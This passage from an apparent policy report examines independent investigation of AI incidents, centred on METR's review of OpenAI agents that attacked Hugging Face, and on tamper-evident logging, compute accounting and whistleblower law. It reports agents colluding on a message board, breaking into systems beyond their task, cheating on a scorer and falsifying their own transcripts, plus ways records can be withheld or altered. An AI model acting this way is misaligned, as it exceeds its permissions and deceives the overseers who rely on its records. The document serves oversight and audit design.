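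OpenAI had chosen these transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. This is a sensible way to find the worst behaviour quickly, but it can miss agents that helped in less obvious ways. During a second visit, on August 5 and 6, Wijk and colleagues tested the set by picking 100 messages at random from the board and trying to find the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they could find the agents behind only three of these. OpenAI later found the agents behind six. It then repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity.

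OpenAI invited the investigators back on August 15 and 16 and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time OpenAI had selected the transcripts with a simple search for any agent that had interacted with the main message board during the test. The investigators repeated their check on 100 messages. They found the exact action that had produced 93 of them and linked another six to an agent in the set, which left one unexplained. With one miss in 100, the true share of messages that the set couldn't explain could be as high as about 5%, so the set was probably close to complete for the message board. Because some transcripts had missing parts, the investigators estimated that they had covered a bit over 90% of the activity itself.

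The test works because the messages and the transcripts are separate records of the same events. It can't detect an agent that never used the board, and both sets of records came from OpenAI. But it takes little effort, and a regulator could require a similar test in every investigation.

The additional data changed the findings. With the smaller set, the investigators had thought a recurring name on the board, "PHASEONE", meant a stage of a project. It actually referred to an agent, usually one that had assigned work to many others. The investigators did not learn until the third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts.

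Anthropic had a similar problem with the AI-assisted search of roughly 141,000 transcripts that preceded its July disclosure of three break-ins. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed them in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth break-in, from January. So the outside investigation was useful before it had properly begun, because staff had to assemble records for an outsider to examine.

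Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known break-ins again and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a search that catches only 70% of break-ins would still find all four about 24% of the time. The four break-ins also all came from the same evaluation partner's tests, and Claude was reviewing the behaviour of other Claude models.

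### What a random sample can reveal

At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts in the METR investigation, or about 7%, contained entries that agents had falsified. If an investigator reads 30 records at random from a large set in which 7% are falsified, each record has a 93% chance of being genuine. The chance that all 30 are genuine is 0.93³⁰, or about 11%. The chance that the sample contains at least one falsified record is therefore:

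1 − 0.93³⁰ ≈ 0.89, or 89%

A sample of 64 raises the chance to 99%. Rarer falsification is much harder to catch. If only 1% of the records are falsified, a sample of 30 has a 26% chance of including a falsified record, and an investigator needs to read 299 records to raise that chance to 95%.

The calculation assumes that the investigator samples from the whole set and recognises a falsified record when reading it. Suppose Larch has 1,000 transcripts, of which 70 are falsified, and gives the investigator 700 that include only ten of the falsified ones. The rate in the set falls to 1.4%, and the chance that a sample of 30 contains at least one falls to about 35%. If Larch withholds all 70, the investigator won't find any, even by reading every transcript supplied.

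Recognition matters just as much:

| What the investigator receives | Share of falsified records the investigator recognises | Chance that a sample of 30 exposes at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Complete set, 7% falsified | All | 89% |
| Complete set, 7% falsified | Half | 66% |
| Complete set, 7% falsified | One in ten | 19% |
| Incomplete set, 1.4% falsified | All | 35% |
| Set with every falsified record withheld | All | 0% |

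These figures are also right only if each falsified record gives the investigator an independent chance of detecting the falsification. If every falsified record uses the same trick and the investigator doesn't know it, a larger sample doesn't help, because the falsified records all look genuine.

The METR investigation had this problem. At the final rate of about 7%, about 20 of the first 285 or so transcripts would have contained falsified entries, far too many to miss by chance alone. But those transcripts weren't a random sample, and an early automated search for deception missed the falsification. Even the later search missed at least one case that the investigators knew about, so Wijk and colleagues expect the true share to be somewhat above 7%. Subtler changes would have been harder to find than the ones they found, which were all small, obvious tests that the agents apparently meant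 to fool the automated scorer of the hacking test, not a human investigator.

A random sample is a good way for a regulator to catch careless falsification, provided it first checks that the records are complete. To catch careful falsification, the regulator needs a second record that the falsifier couldn't access.

### Comparing records with the victim's

Hugging Face had such a record. It hired outside forensic specialists, and Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes its reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. Hugging Face recovered these actions from logs on a rented computing environment that the agents had used, which probably explains why its timeline starts two days before the break-in.

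The two investigations agree on the basic event but differ on the motive. Hugging Face believed the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, and they had found a way to generate the expected answers. They wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers, so they looked for a way to make cheating look legitimate.

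A victim's logs can confirm what happened on the victim's systems, but the evidence about why it happened comes almost entirely from the developer. An investigator could combine the two by taking a random sample of the actions that Hugging Face recorded and looking for each one in OpenAI's transcripts. OpenAI would have had no control over which actions were checked, and an action with no match would suggest that a transcript was missing.

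Dates need outside confirmation too. The transcripts didn't include a time for each action, so the investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent had seen a clock. OpenAI looked up 20 exact times to test the method. The median error was about 12 seconds where there were plenty of clock readings, but the worst estimate was about nine hours off. The estimates are good enough to put most events in order, but a regulator would want better evidence if a 72-hour deadline depended on the time of a single entry.

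This step isn't available when the victim noticed nothing or the model never left its developer's machines.

### Interviews and reruns

The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, mostly to learn how the data sets were put together and how the researchers interpreted the agents' behaviour. They found the staff forthcoming. A fuller check would also cover the people who handled the alerts in June, to find out whether their misjudgement was honest.

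Wijk and colleagues couldn't query the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a reasonable precaution after the model had attacked another company, and encryption keeps the evidence intact. But the investigators couldn't test whether the model would do the same thing again, whether different instructions would have stopped it, or whether it would have done something worse. OpenAI could have allowed supervised tests on an isolated copy, although this would have carried some risk, given the model's earlier behavior in an environment that was supposed to be isolated.

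More transcripts may not fully make up for the missing model. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested trade-offs of this kind by training small neural networks to act as auditors. In one experiment, the auditor had to tell whether a developer had reported a model's real answer to a query or swapped in its answer to a different query. Access to the model's internal calculations was decisive, and extra data couldn't fully replace it. In another, the auditor had to detect lies by four large language models. Seeing one layer of the model's internal activity was crucial, while more data and computing power helped modestly.

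The swapped-answer experiment used small classifiers that Goyal and colleagues trained themselves, so the result may not apply to the records of an AI agent. But it suggests that a regulator worried about manipulation should be reluctant to accept more paperwork in exchange for less access to the model.

### Did OpenAI stage or overstate the incident?

Some people thought the breach was a marketing stunt. Platformer quotes a social media user who called the story "basically a marketing pitch for their models", a claim Platformer calls ridiculous.

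Hugging Face's discovery of the breach was already evidence against staging, and the METR investigation adds stronger evidence. Under their instructions, the agents had to use one specific weakness in the target software and would fail if they used any other approach. Roughly 700 agents joined the attack, and many recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task. To fake this, OpenAI would have had to produce about 1,300 very long transcripts consistent with more than 70,000 messages and files, and make all of it match Hugging Face's own logs.

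Staging is harder to rule out when it happens in training, because a developer could train a model to misbehave and then give it innocent instructions. One OpenAI researcher said that agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in some cases, which might explain why so many joined the attack. The investigation's scope did not include this question, and OpenAI redacted some details of how it had trained and used the main model. But nothing suggests that OpenAI wanted the attack, and training agents to work together has obvious commercial uses.

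The test's design is a more plausible partial explanation. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the intended weakness. An agent given an impossible task has a strong incentive to look for ways to cheat, and that search led many agents to the server where they found one another. The incident was still real, even if a badly designed test was partly responsible, and agents will presumably meet impossible tasks in ordinary work too.

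Whether OpenAI overstated or understated the damage is still unresolved. The investigators could count the agents and describe their conduct, but the extent of the security compromise was outside the scope of their investigation.

### Using AI to investigate AI

Wijk and colleagues had three people and six days to read a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they gave most of the work to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model. METR took no payment from OpenAI, in keeping with its usual policy, but it accepted free use of the model, worth about $400,000.

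GPT-5.6 Sol was also under investigation, since it accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators found that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the AI reviewer didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reviewer suggested that the first might have been too harsh, partly because the agent had "gotten approval from the board". Semafor pointed out that this was the board the agents were using to plot with one another.

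The AI reviewers also made plain mistakes, such as overlooking a lot of data for an early chart. The investigators spot-checked the work but admit that they had to trust much of it, and that they might not have noticed if the model had lied. A second review by another company's model would have been a useful check. Running an openly available model on OpenAI's own computers would have avoided sending OpenAI's secrets to a competitor, which OpenAI might have objected to.

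### Who controls what gets published?

OpenAI could redact any non-public information, apart from a high-level description of the scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. The investigators' private report had included more than 100, so they paraphrased some of the others. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response.

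Wijk and colleagues also disclose a less visible pressure. They knew that a harsh report might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident, and they write that "these considerations impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions. The admission is to their credit, but readers can't tell which sentences would have been different without this pressure. It would exist even if OpenAI had requested no changes, because METR's access depends on staying on good terms with the companies.

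Several commentators on AI safety thought the team was too small and the scope far too narrow. One argued that no other industry would call such an investigation independent, and wanted something closer to the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. Goyal and colleagues cite the same restrictions as evidence that auditors' authority remains unresolved. Wijk and colleagues are more favourable. They think the exercise "sets an excellent precedent", and point out that OpenAI shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts while its own investigation was still going on.

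The critics are right about the terms, but the findings still deserve considerable trust. Many of them embarrass OpenAI, and the investigators describe the gaps in their evidence at length. OpenAI also invited them back twice after their drafts had exposed those gaps, which would have been foolish if it were set on hiding something. The investigation is a flawed precedent, though, because another developer could offer the same terms, choose dates that leave out its worst decisions, and truthfully say that it had followed OpenAI's example.

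The terms of METR's work have varied. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. They reported that Anthropic made no redactions, and said they expected different terms in future. In November, METR published a separate study, with many redactions, of how quickly Anthropic's AI development was speeding up. According to ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made it "harder for others to check METR's work", but argued that the missing details could have helped others to go faster.

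That is a fair reason to keep some information from the public, but a weaker one for keeping it from a regulator, who could read the full version in confidence and check whether the redactions hid anything that mattered to the conclusions.

### METR's proposal for root-cause investigations

Shortly before METR began work at OpenAI, it proposed how developers should handle incidents in which agents act against their users' or developers' intentions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, developers would keep systematic records of these incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would ideally lead these investigations, or at least review them closely. METR had already documented 44 such incidents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a report published in May.

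The investigators would first establish which models were involved, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. The investigators would then look for the cause, checking whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour and whether it appeared suddenly. They would also assess whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause or only the symptom that happened to be noticed.

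Answering these questions takes much more access than the three investigators had at OpenAI:

| What METR proposed | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or environments in which to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, covering a bit over 90% of the message board activity |
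| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar behaviour | Out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

For the most thorough investigations, METR would also like to retrain the model without parts of its training data and see whether the behaviour changes. This could show a cause more convincingly than any transcript, but retraining a large model is expensive, so it is probably realistic only for the worst incidents or on a smaller scale.

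The Decoder notes that METR also sees a place for narrower investigations that establish the basic facts quickly. The work at OpenAI fits that description better than it fits the full proposal. A regulator could sensibly use both, by briefly checking every serious self-report and investigating the root cause when that check finds missing records, conflicting dates or behaviour that nobody can explain.

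Anthropic's agreement with METR is closer to the full version. According to the Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, METR would see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees could share confidential information with it. Both terms address weaknesses in the OpenAI investigation. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree, so Anthropic could still end the work while METR had questions.

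## What can independent logging prove, and what can it not?

The METR investigation relied on records that OpenAI had kept, and agents had managed to falsify some of them. A tamper-evident log, a record built so that a reader can detect later changes to its entries, would have removed some of the doubt. How much it removes depends on three properties:

- **Integrity:** nobody has changed the entries since they went into the log.
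- **Completeness:** nothing is missing.
- **Truth at entry:** the entries were accurate when they went in.

Suppose one of Larch's models escapes during a test. If Larch later deletes the entry about it, the log loses its integrity. If staff switched the logger off before the escape, the log is incomplete. If an engineer recorded the escape as a network fault, that entry was false from the start. Cryptography protects integrity very well and helps with completeness, but it can't ensure that an entry is true.

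### Hash chains

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. The same data always produces the same hash, and even a tiny change produces a completely different one. In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also depends on the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), m_i)

Here m_i is entry number i, h_i is its hash and H is the hash function. Suppose Larch logs how many unauthorised connections its test environment makes each hour. To keep the arithmetic simple, we use a toy hash function that multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds 13 times the new entry, and keeps the last two digits. The chain starts from 10, and the first three entries are 2, 4 and 1.

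1. 7 × 10 + 13 × 2 = 96, so the first hash is 96.
2. 7 × 96 + 13 × 4 = 724, so the second hash is 24.
3. 7 × 24 + 13 × 1 = 181, so the third hash is 81.

Larch later changes the second entry from 4 to 0:

| Hour | Original entry | Original hash | Altered entry | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 96 | 2 | 96 |
| 2 | 4 | 24 | 0 | 72 |
| 3 | 1 | 81 | 1 | 17 |

If Larch changes only the entry, an auditor who repeats the calculation gets 72 where the log has 24. If Larch corrects that hash too, the third hash no longer matches, so Larch has to recalculate every hash after the altered entry. A computer can do this almost instantly, and the log is then consistent again, except that it ends in 17 instead of 81. The auditor will notice only if somebody outside Larch recorded the 81.

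The toy function is too weak for real use, since Larch could get back to 81 by also changing the third entry to 29. A standard function such as SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs, and nobody knows a practical way to change the entries and still get the original output.

*NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for recording what AI agents do, credits the cryptographers Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey with a variant for computers that an intruder might take over. The computer replaces its secret key after each entry and destroys the old one, so an intruder who breaks in at noon can't alter the morning's entries undetected. This would suit a developer whose agents sometimes seize administrator rights. But a developer that had kept a copy of the first key could still rewrite the log.

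### Merkle trees

To prove that one entry belongs to a hash chain, Larch may have to hand over every entry after it. A Merkle tree avoids this. Larch hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, called the root, is left. Eight entries give eight hashes, then four, then two, then the root.

To prove that entry 3 is among the eight, Larch supplies three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The auditor hashes entry 3, combines the result with each of these in turn, and checks that the final result matches the root. Eight is 2³, so the proof takes three hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. The proof for a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries therefore takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. *Right to History* (2026) cites an older design in which the proof for a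 log of 80 million events took about 3 kilobytes.

The auditor sees entry 3 but no other entries, which matters when the rest of the log contains trade secrets. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. This proof needs at most 21 hashes for a log of 1,048,576 entries, according to the formula in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling. A regulator could check every day that Larch had only added to its log, without reading any of it.

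### Why an outsider needs the latest hash

A log that never leaves the company can be tamper-evident, but as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, its readers still have to trust the company. Larch remedies this with little effort by sending its latest hash to a regulator, a timestamping service or several recipients at regular intervals. Some systems publish the hash on a blockchain instead, but a few known recipients would probably work just as well.

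The interval between hashes matters because Larch can rewrite anything it has added since the last hash it sent. If it sends one every hour, it has at most an hour to change an entry. The recipient can also reply with a new random number that Larch must include in its next entry, which stops Larch from preparing later entries in advance. An investigator then knows roughly when each entry went into the log. If Larch logs an escape on Monday afternoon, it can't claim in a dispute over a 72-hour deadline that it first heard on Thursday. But the log doesn't show whether anyone at Larch knew about the escape before it was logged.

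A hash can show that a record has changed, but it can't restore the original. Suppose OpenAI had deposited daily hashes of the message board that its agents used during the Hugging Face attack with an outside party. The investigators could then have checked whether the July 20 copy still contained everything from the week before. If it didn't, they would have known that messages were missing, but not what was in them.

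### Certificate Transparency

The best working precedent is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Companies called certification authorities issue these certificates, and if one issues a certificate to the wrong person, that person can impersonate the site. The logs let website owners look for certificates they never requested. Chrome and Safari require signed timestamps from at least two logs, according to Certificate Transparency's website. Feisty Duck's *Waiting for Static CT Logs* reports that many logs contain more than two billion certificates, so the mathematics works at a very large scale.

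But the system protects less in practice than its design suggests. Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency*, a 2023 blog post, explains that websites couldn't wait for a log to update its tree before getting a certificate. So the log returns a signed promise to add the certificate, usually within 24 hours, and the browser checks the promise instead of the tree. A dishonest authority working with two dishonest logs could still get browsers to accept a certificate that was never made public.

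A dishonest log operator could also show different versions of the log to different viewers. Each version would have its own root, and every proof would work within that version. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that this defeats the auditing they describe, and that users therefore have to treat each log as a trusted party. Browsers were originally supposed to "gossip" by comparing roots with one another, but according to Educated Guesswork, no browser is known to have done so. Chrome instead checks a small share of connections against Google's own records, which requires trusting Google.

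Another answer is to use witnesses, independent servers that sign a log's root only if it extends the last one they signed. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* lists several witnesses that IPng runs. It also lists a log that IPng retired because of a software bug, which shows that a log can fail without anyone being dishonest.

Larch could do the same by filing one root with a regulator and giving its auditor a log with a different root. This should be easier to prevent than on the web, because a developer's log has only a few readers. The auditor can get the root from the regulator instead of from Larch.

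The incentive to log is harder to copy. Certificate authorities have a strong reason to log every certificate, because a certificate is useless if browsers reject it for not being logged. A model's escape, by contrast, can happen whether or not anyone logs it. A developer could set up its computers to refuse any training run or test that doesn't have a receipt from the log, but this would record only what staff had planned to do.

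### Can a log show that nothing is missing?

A log can't prove its own completeness, however good the cryptography. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves this with an example. Suppose a company claims that a person approves every email its agent sends. In one possible month, the agent sends two approved emails and logs both. In another, it also sends a third email without approval and doesn't log it. The two logs are identical, including every hash and signature, so any test that uses only the log gives the same result for both months. Since the claim is true in one month and false in the other, no reliable test can confirm it from the log alone.

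Disproving the claim is easier. One genuine email without an approval is enough, provided the approval records are complete.

Some papers on logging systems state this limit more clearly than others. *Mandato* (2026), which presents a system that checks agents' actions against signed permissions, says that an auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator. Given Zhao's argument, this can hold only for actions that pass through the system. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a research prototype, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

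The simplest way to make omissions harder to hide is to number the entries. If the log goes from 1041 to 1043, somebody has removed an entry or failed to file it. Numbering doesn't expose an event that never received a number, so it works best when Larch has to log each test before it starts. A test with a logged start but no result would then stand out.

A logger can also write a regular "heartbeat" entry to show that it is running. If Larch's logger writes one every minute and staff switch it off from 2:00 to 2:40, about 40 heartbeats will be missing. The gap shows which period to investigate, but not what happened then or whether the logger crashed. Larch could also hide the gap by adding the missing heartbeats later, unless an outsider receives each heartbeat as it is written. If the logger is running but nobody has set it to record outgoing connections, the heartbeats will look normal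 even during an escape.

### Compute accounting

The third measure is compute accounting, which Brundage and colleagues define as systematically tracking the use of computing power to verify that a company used it as described. It can reveal large activities that are missing from the log.

Suppose Larch has 100,000 AI chips, which can provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Its records account for 66 million, including idle time and repairs, which leaves 6 million unexplained. If each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the missing hours could cover about 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations. That is less than a tenth of the American threshold of 10²⁶, so Larch can't have hidden a full run above the threshold in that month. But if the same gap appeared every month for a year, the total would be just over 10²⁶.

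The calculation depends on a reliable count of the chips and an accurate description of how they were used. Larch could account for every hour while describing a training run as customer traffic. Brundage and colleagues consider compute accounting technically difficult, and note that a gap may mean only that the company doesn't fully understand its own activities.

Compute accounting is therefore useful for triggers based on the size of a training run but nearly useless for most incidents, because a model can, for example, break out of a test environment without using a noticeable share of the company's computing power.

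### Records that somebody else writes

To find small omissions, an investigator needs a record that the developer didn't write. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such a record adds by studying harnesses, the programs that run AI agents, call tools for them and usually write the only record of what the agents did.

Dai and colleagues first gave one harness a hash chain and made it write false records of 28 runs. In 14 records it left out a reply from the model, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 records passed the hash chain check, because nobody had changed them after the harness wrote them. Dai and colleagues had also kept a separate ledger of the traffic between the harness and the model, and comparing the records with this ledger exposed all 28.

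In a harder test, Dai and colleagues fixed the rules for comparison before producing the records. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for added or changed text raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In an earlier test, the rules also caught most of the alterations, but they flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records until the researchers added more exceptions. A regulator would need to write the rules for each log format carefully and test them on records that nobody disputes.

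Careful reading was a poor substitute. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority, identified 37% of the altered records and wrongly suspected 10% of the unaltered ones. Omissions also don't always indicate tampering. In 19 of 28 runs, SWE-agent, a widely used harness that Dai and colleagues ran without changes, left out requests that the model had made.

A second record can also help show whether an entry was true when it was made. In another experiment, a harness gave both the model and the record a false result, reporting that a failed software test had passed. The ledger of model traffic contained the false result because the model had received it. In all 11 cases, a separate log of the programs that had run showed that the test had failed.

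The results come from coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so they may not carry over to hundreds of agents working for days. Dai and colleagues checked their ledger against the copies that the model's provider had kept, and all 708 matched exactly. That is an outside check for a company that rents a model, but not for a frontier developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic testing its own model, because the provider is then the company under investigation.

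An investigator of a frontier developer would have to look elsewhere:

- A cloud provider can see which chips were running and how much data left the building, though usually not what a model was doing. Some cloud providers are also investors in the developers they serve, and a developer that owns its data centres may not use one.
- A network operator can see where connections went and how large they were, but encryption usually hides the contents.
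- A victim may have logs of its own, as Hugging Face did.

A network operator's records might have alerted Anthropic that its test machines were online, but only if someone had looked at them.

A mismatch between an agent's log and an independent one doesn't prove that the agent concealed anything. In one of Zhao's teaching examples, an agent's signed log lists three emails, while the company's mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have left out the fourth, or a person who shared the account may have sent it.

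### Who holds the log, and who may read it?

If Larch holds the log and a regulator holds only the hashes, Larch can still delete the log. The regulator would know it was gone but could not recover the evidence from the hashes. Zhao recommends treating a lost log as a failure of record-keeping and leaving the original question undecided. That is fair to an honest company whose storage failed, but if the penalty for losing a log is smaller than the penalty for what it contains, a dishonest company has a reason to delete it.

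An outside custodian could keep an encrypted copy of the logs, with the key divided so that neither the custodian nor the regulator could open it alone. Copying every log would be expensive, so it would make more sense to copy those from high-risk tests and store only hashes of the rest.

Investigators need more access than the public, but they don't need to see everything. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on company premises, use secured devices or read sensitive material in isolated "clean rooms". Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested protected hardware that lets each side keep its information from the other, but so far only on small systems not in commercial use. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) also list tiered access and time limits, and point out that access to technical records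 such as logs improves an audit but increases the risk of a leak.

Cryptography also offers some protection for sensitive data in the logs. Agent Flight Recorder encrypts the contents of each entry and lets the operator disclose one event at a time. Mandato can replace a sensitive value, such as a customer's name, with its hash, and the company can reveal the name later if an investigator needs it. Anyone with a list of customers could identify the name behind a plain hash by hashing each name on the list and looking for a match. Adding a secret random number to the name before hashing prevents this.

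Requests for particular entries can also show Larch what an auditor suspects, for example if the auditor asks for the entries from one afternoon in May. Certificate Transparency has a similar problem, because a browser that queries a log about a certificate reveals which site its user is visiting. An auditor can avoid revealing their suspicions by requesting a larger set of entries or by reading a custodian's copy.

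Logs also have to last long enough. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep their logs for at least six months. Anthropic didn't find its fourth break-in, which happened in January, until August, so six months might not have been enough. But keeping logs longer means keeping more personal data, and Zhao recommends that an independent record contain only the information needed for the check.

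### What works today?

Hash chains, Merkle trees and trusted timestamps are mature, and a company could use them for one system now. Covering everything a frontier developer does is much harder. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues placed tamper-evident logging across a company's infrastructure at the highest of their four assurance levels, which they called infeasible at the time but thought might become possible in late 2027 if large investments began soon. That level would also require proof from the hardware that it hadn't been modified, and auditors would take some chips apart to look for tampering. Detailed compute accounting is part of the third level, which they thought might be possible in early 2027.

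Progress since then has mostly been on a smaller scale. Several research groups published prototypes in 2026 that make tamper-evident records of individual agents. Dai and colleagues built the core of their outside ledger from standard parts, in about 230 lines of code. But none of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. No frontier developer appears to have announced a company-wide log that outsiders can verify.

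Standards are also unfinished. Zhao describes a draft internet standard for AI agents that requires tamper-evident audit records. The draft creates no legal duty, and its minimum fields leave out details such as the recipient of an email. The EU's requirement for automatic event logging applies to high-risk systems from December 2027 at the earliest, and it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

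Regulators can act before the full system is in place. Many of the incidents of 2026 began in hacking tests, so a sensible first step would be to require outside hashes and an independent network record for the environments where those tests run.

### How logs help against a manufactured trigger

A log that was already running can show what happened before an event. Suppose Larch stages an escape by leaving a hole in a test environment. The log might show that staff opened the hole three weeks earlier, ran the same test 40 times, and reported the only run in which a model got out. If Larch had been lodging hashes throughout, it couldn't remove the other 39 runs from the log afterwards. A log that started when Larch declared an incident would miss all of this.

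Logs are also good evidence against exaggeration and convenient timing. If Larch reports a catastrophic loss of control but the log contains only one request to a weather site, the investigator can compare the two. If Larch found an escape in March and reported it in June, the entry from March shows the delay. An invented attack is harder to support, because the network operator and the supposed victim should also have records of a real one.

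An independent log would accurately record a well-staged escape, because the model really did escape. The entry for the hole in the test environment would look the same whether an engineer left it by mistake, for honest research, or to bring in an auditor before a share sale. Independent records could make the staged event more convincing, since they would all show that it happened. To learn why the hole was there, an investigator would need the staff's messages or an account from someone involved.

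## Can staff set off an audit safely, and can false reports be filtered?

Managers control most of what an auditor reads, including incident tickets, self-reports and log settings. Staff are often the only people inside the company who can give an auditor an account that managers didn't write. When Larch's head of security told two engineers to close a hole without opening a ticket, the engineers' memories became the only evidence of the escape. If Larch had staged an escape instead, someone on staff would know why the hole was there.

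Staff may also see a problem before it causes an incident. In October 2026, 20 Democrats in the US House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI about its treatment of safety staff. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the letter cites a *New York Times* account of two employees who warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI's monitoring of its latest models during tests was inadequate. The executives answered that quick testing was necessary to keep releases on schedule. OpenAI has since said that when it replayed the records, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. A replay is easier than live detection because the engineers already know what happened, but the result suggests that the two employees had identified a real weakness.

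### From a worker to an audit

Suppose one of Larch's two engineers wants an outsider to know about the escape. Five things have to happen before an auditor arrives:

1. The engineer decides that the event is serious enough to report.
2. She finds a recipient and accepts the risk of telling them.
3. The recipient reads the report and understands it.
4. Somebody checks it against other evidence.
5. An authority uses a legal power to demand records or order an audit.

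Fear matters most at the second step. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. A report can also stall at the third step if it goes to a general mailbox, as OpenAI's notice to Services Australia did. At the fourth step, an office without technical staff may not know which records to request.

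The fifth step depends on the law. SB 53 gives California no power to order an audit, but the state's attorney general can investigate and sue. His office served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30, 2026, and filed a lawsuit on November 16. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI told CBS News that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has found.

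If the complaint is accurate, investigators learned of about three times as many incidents as the public knew about. The real gap could be smaller if the two counts use different definitions of loss of control. Nothing public suggests that a staff report started the investigation, and the Hugging Face breach was already widely known. The attorney general would need someone to tell him about a less publicized incident.

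The European Commission already has the power to evaluate AI models, so a staff report in the EU could lead to an examination of the model itself. The FRONTIER Act would let a US official order an extra assessment of the largest developers.

### What the laws protect

The main laws and bills differ in who can use them and what they can report:

| Law | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom | Belief required | Status in early December 2026 |
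|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Reasonable cause | In force |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | All employees | Violations of law | Government agencies, managers | Reasonable cause | In force |
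| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others with information from work | Breaches of the AI Act, including attempts to hide them | Employer, authorities, and in some cases the public | Reasonable grounds | Applies to the AI Act since August 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees, independent contractors | AI security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law, failure to respond to a specific danger | Employer, federal authorities, Congress | Reasonable belief | Bill |

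#### California

SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from retaliating against a covered employee for making a protected report, or from using a contract to prevent one. Under the text reproduced by FindLaw, the employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, so a mistaken report can still be protected.

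The definition of a covered employee includes only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a network engineer who saw a model escape might not qualify. Contractors don't qualify either, because lawmakers removed them from the bill, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The state's older whistleblowing law covers all employees, but LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the older law protects reports of suspected violations of law. Under that law, the network engineer could safely report that Larch had missed a legal deadline, but not that it was taking a reckless risk that no law prohibited.

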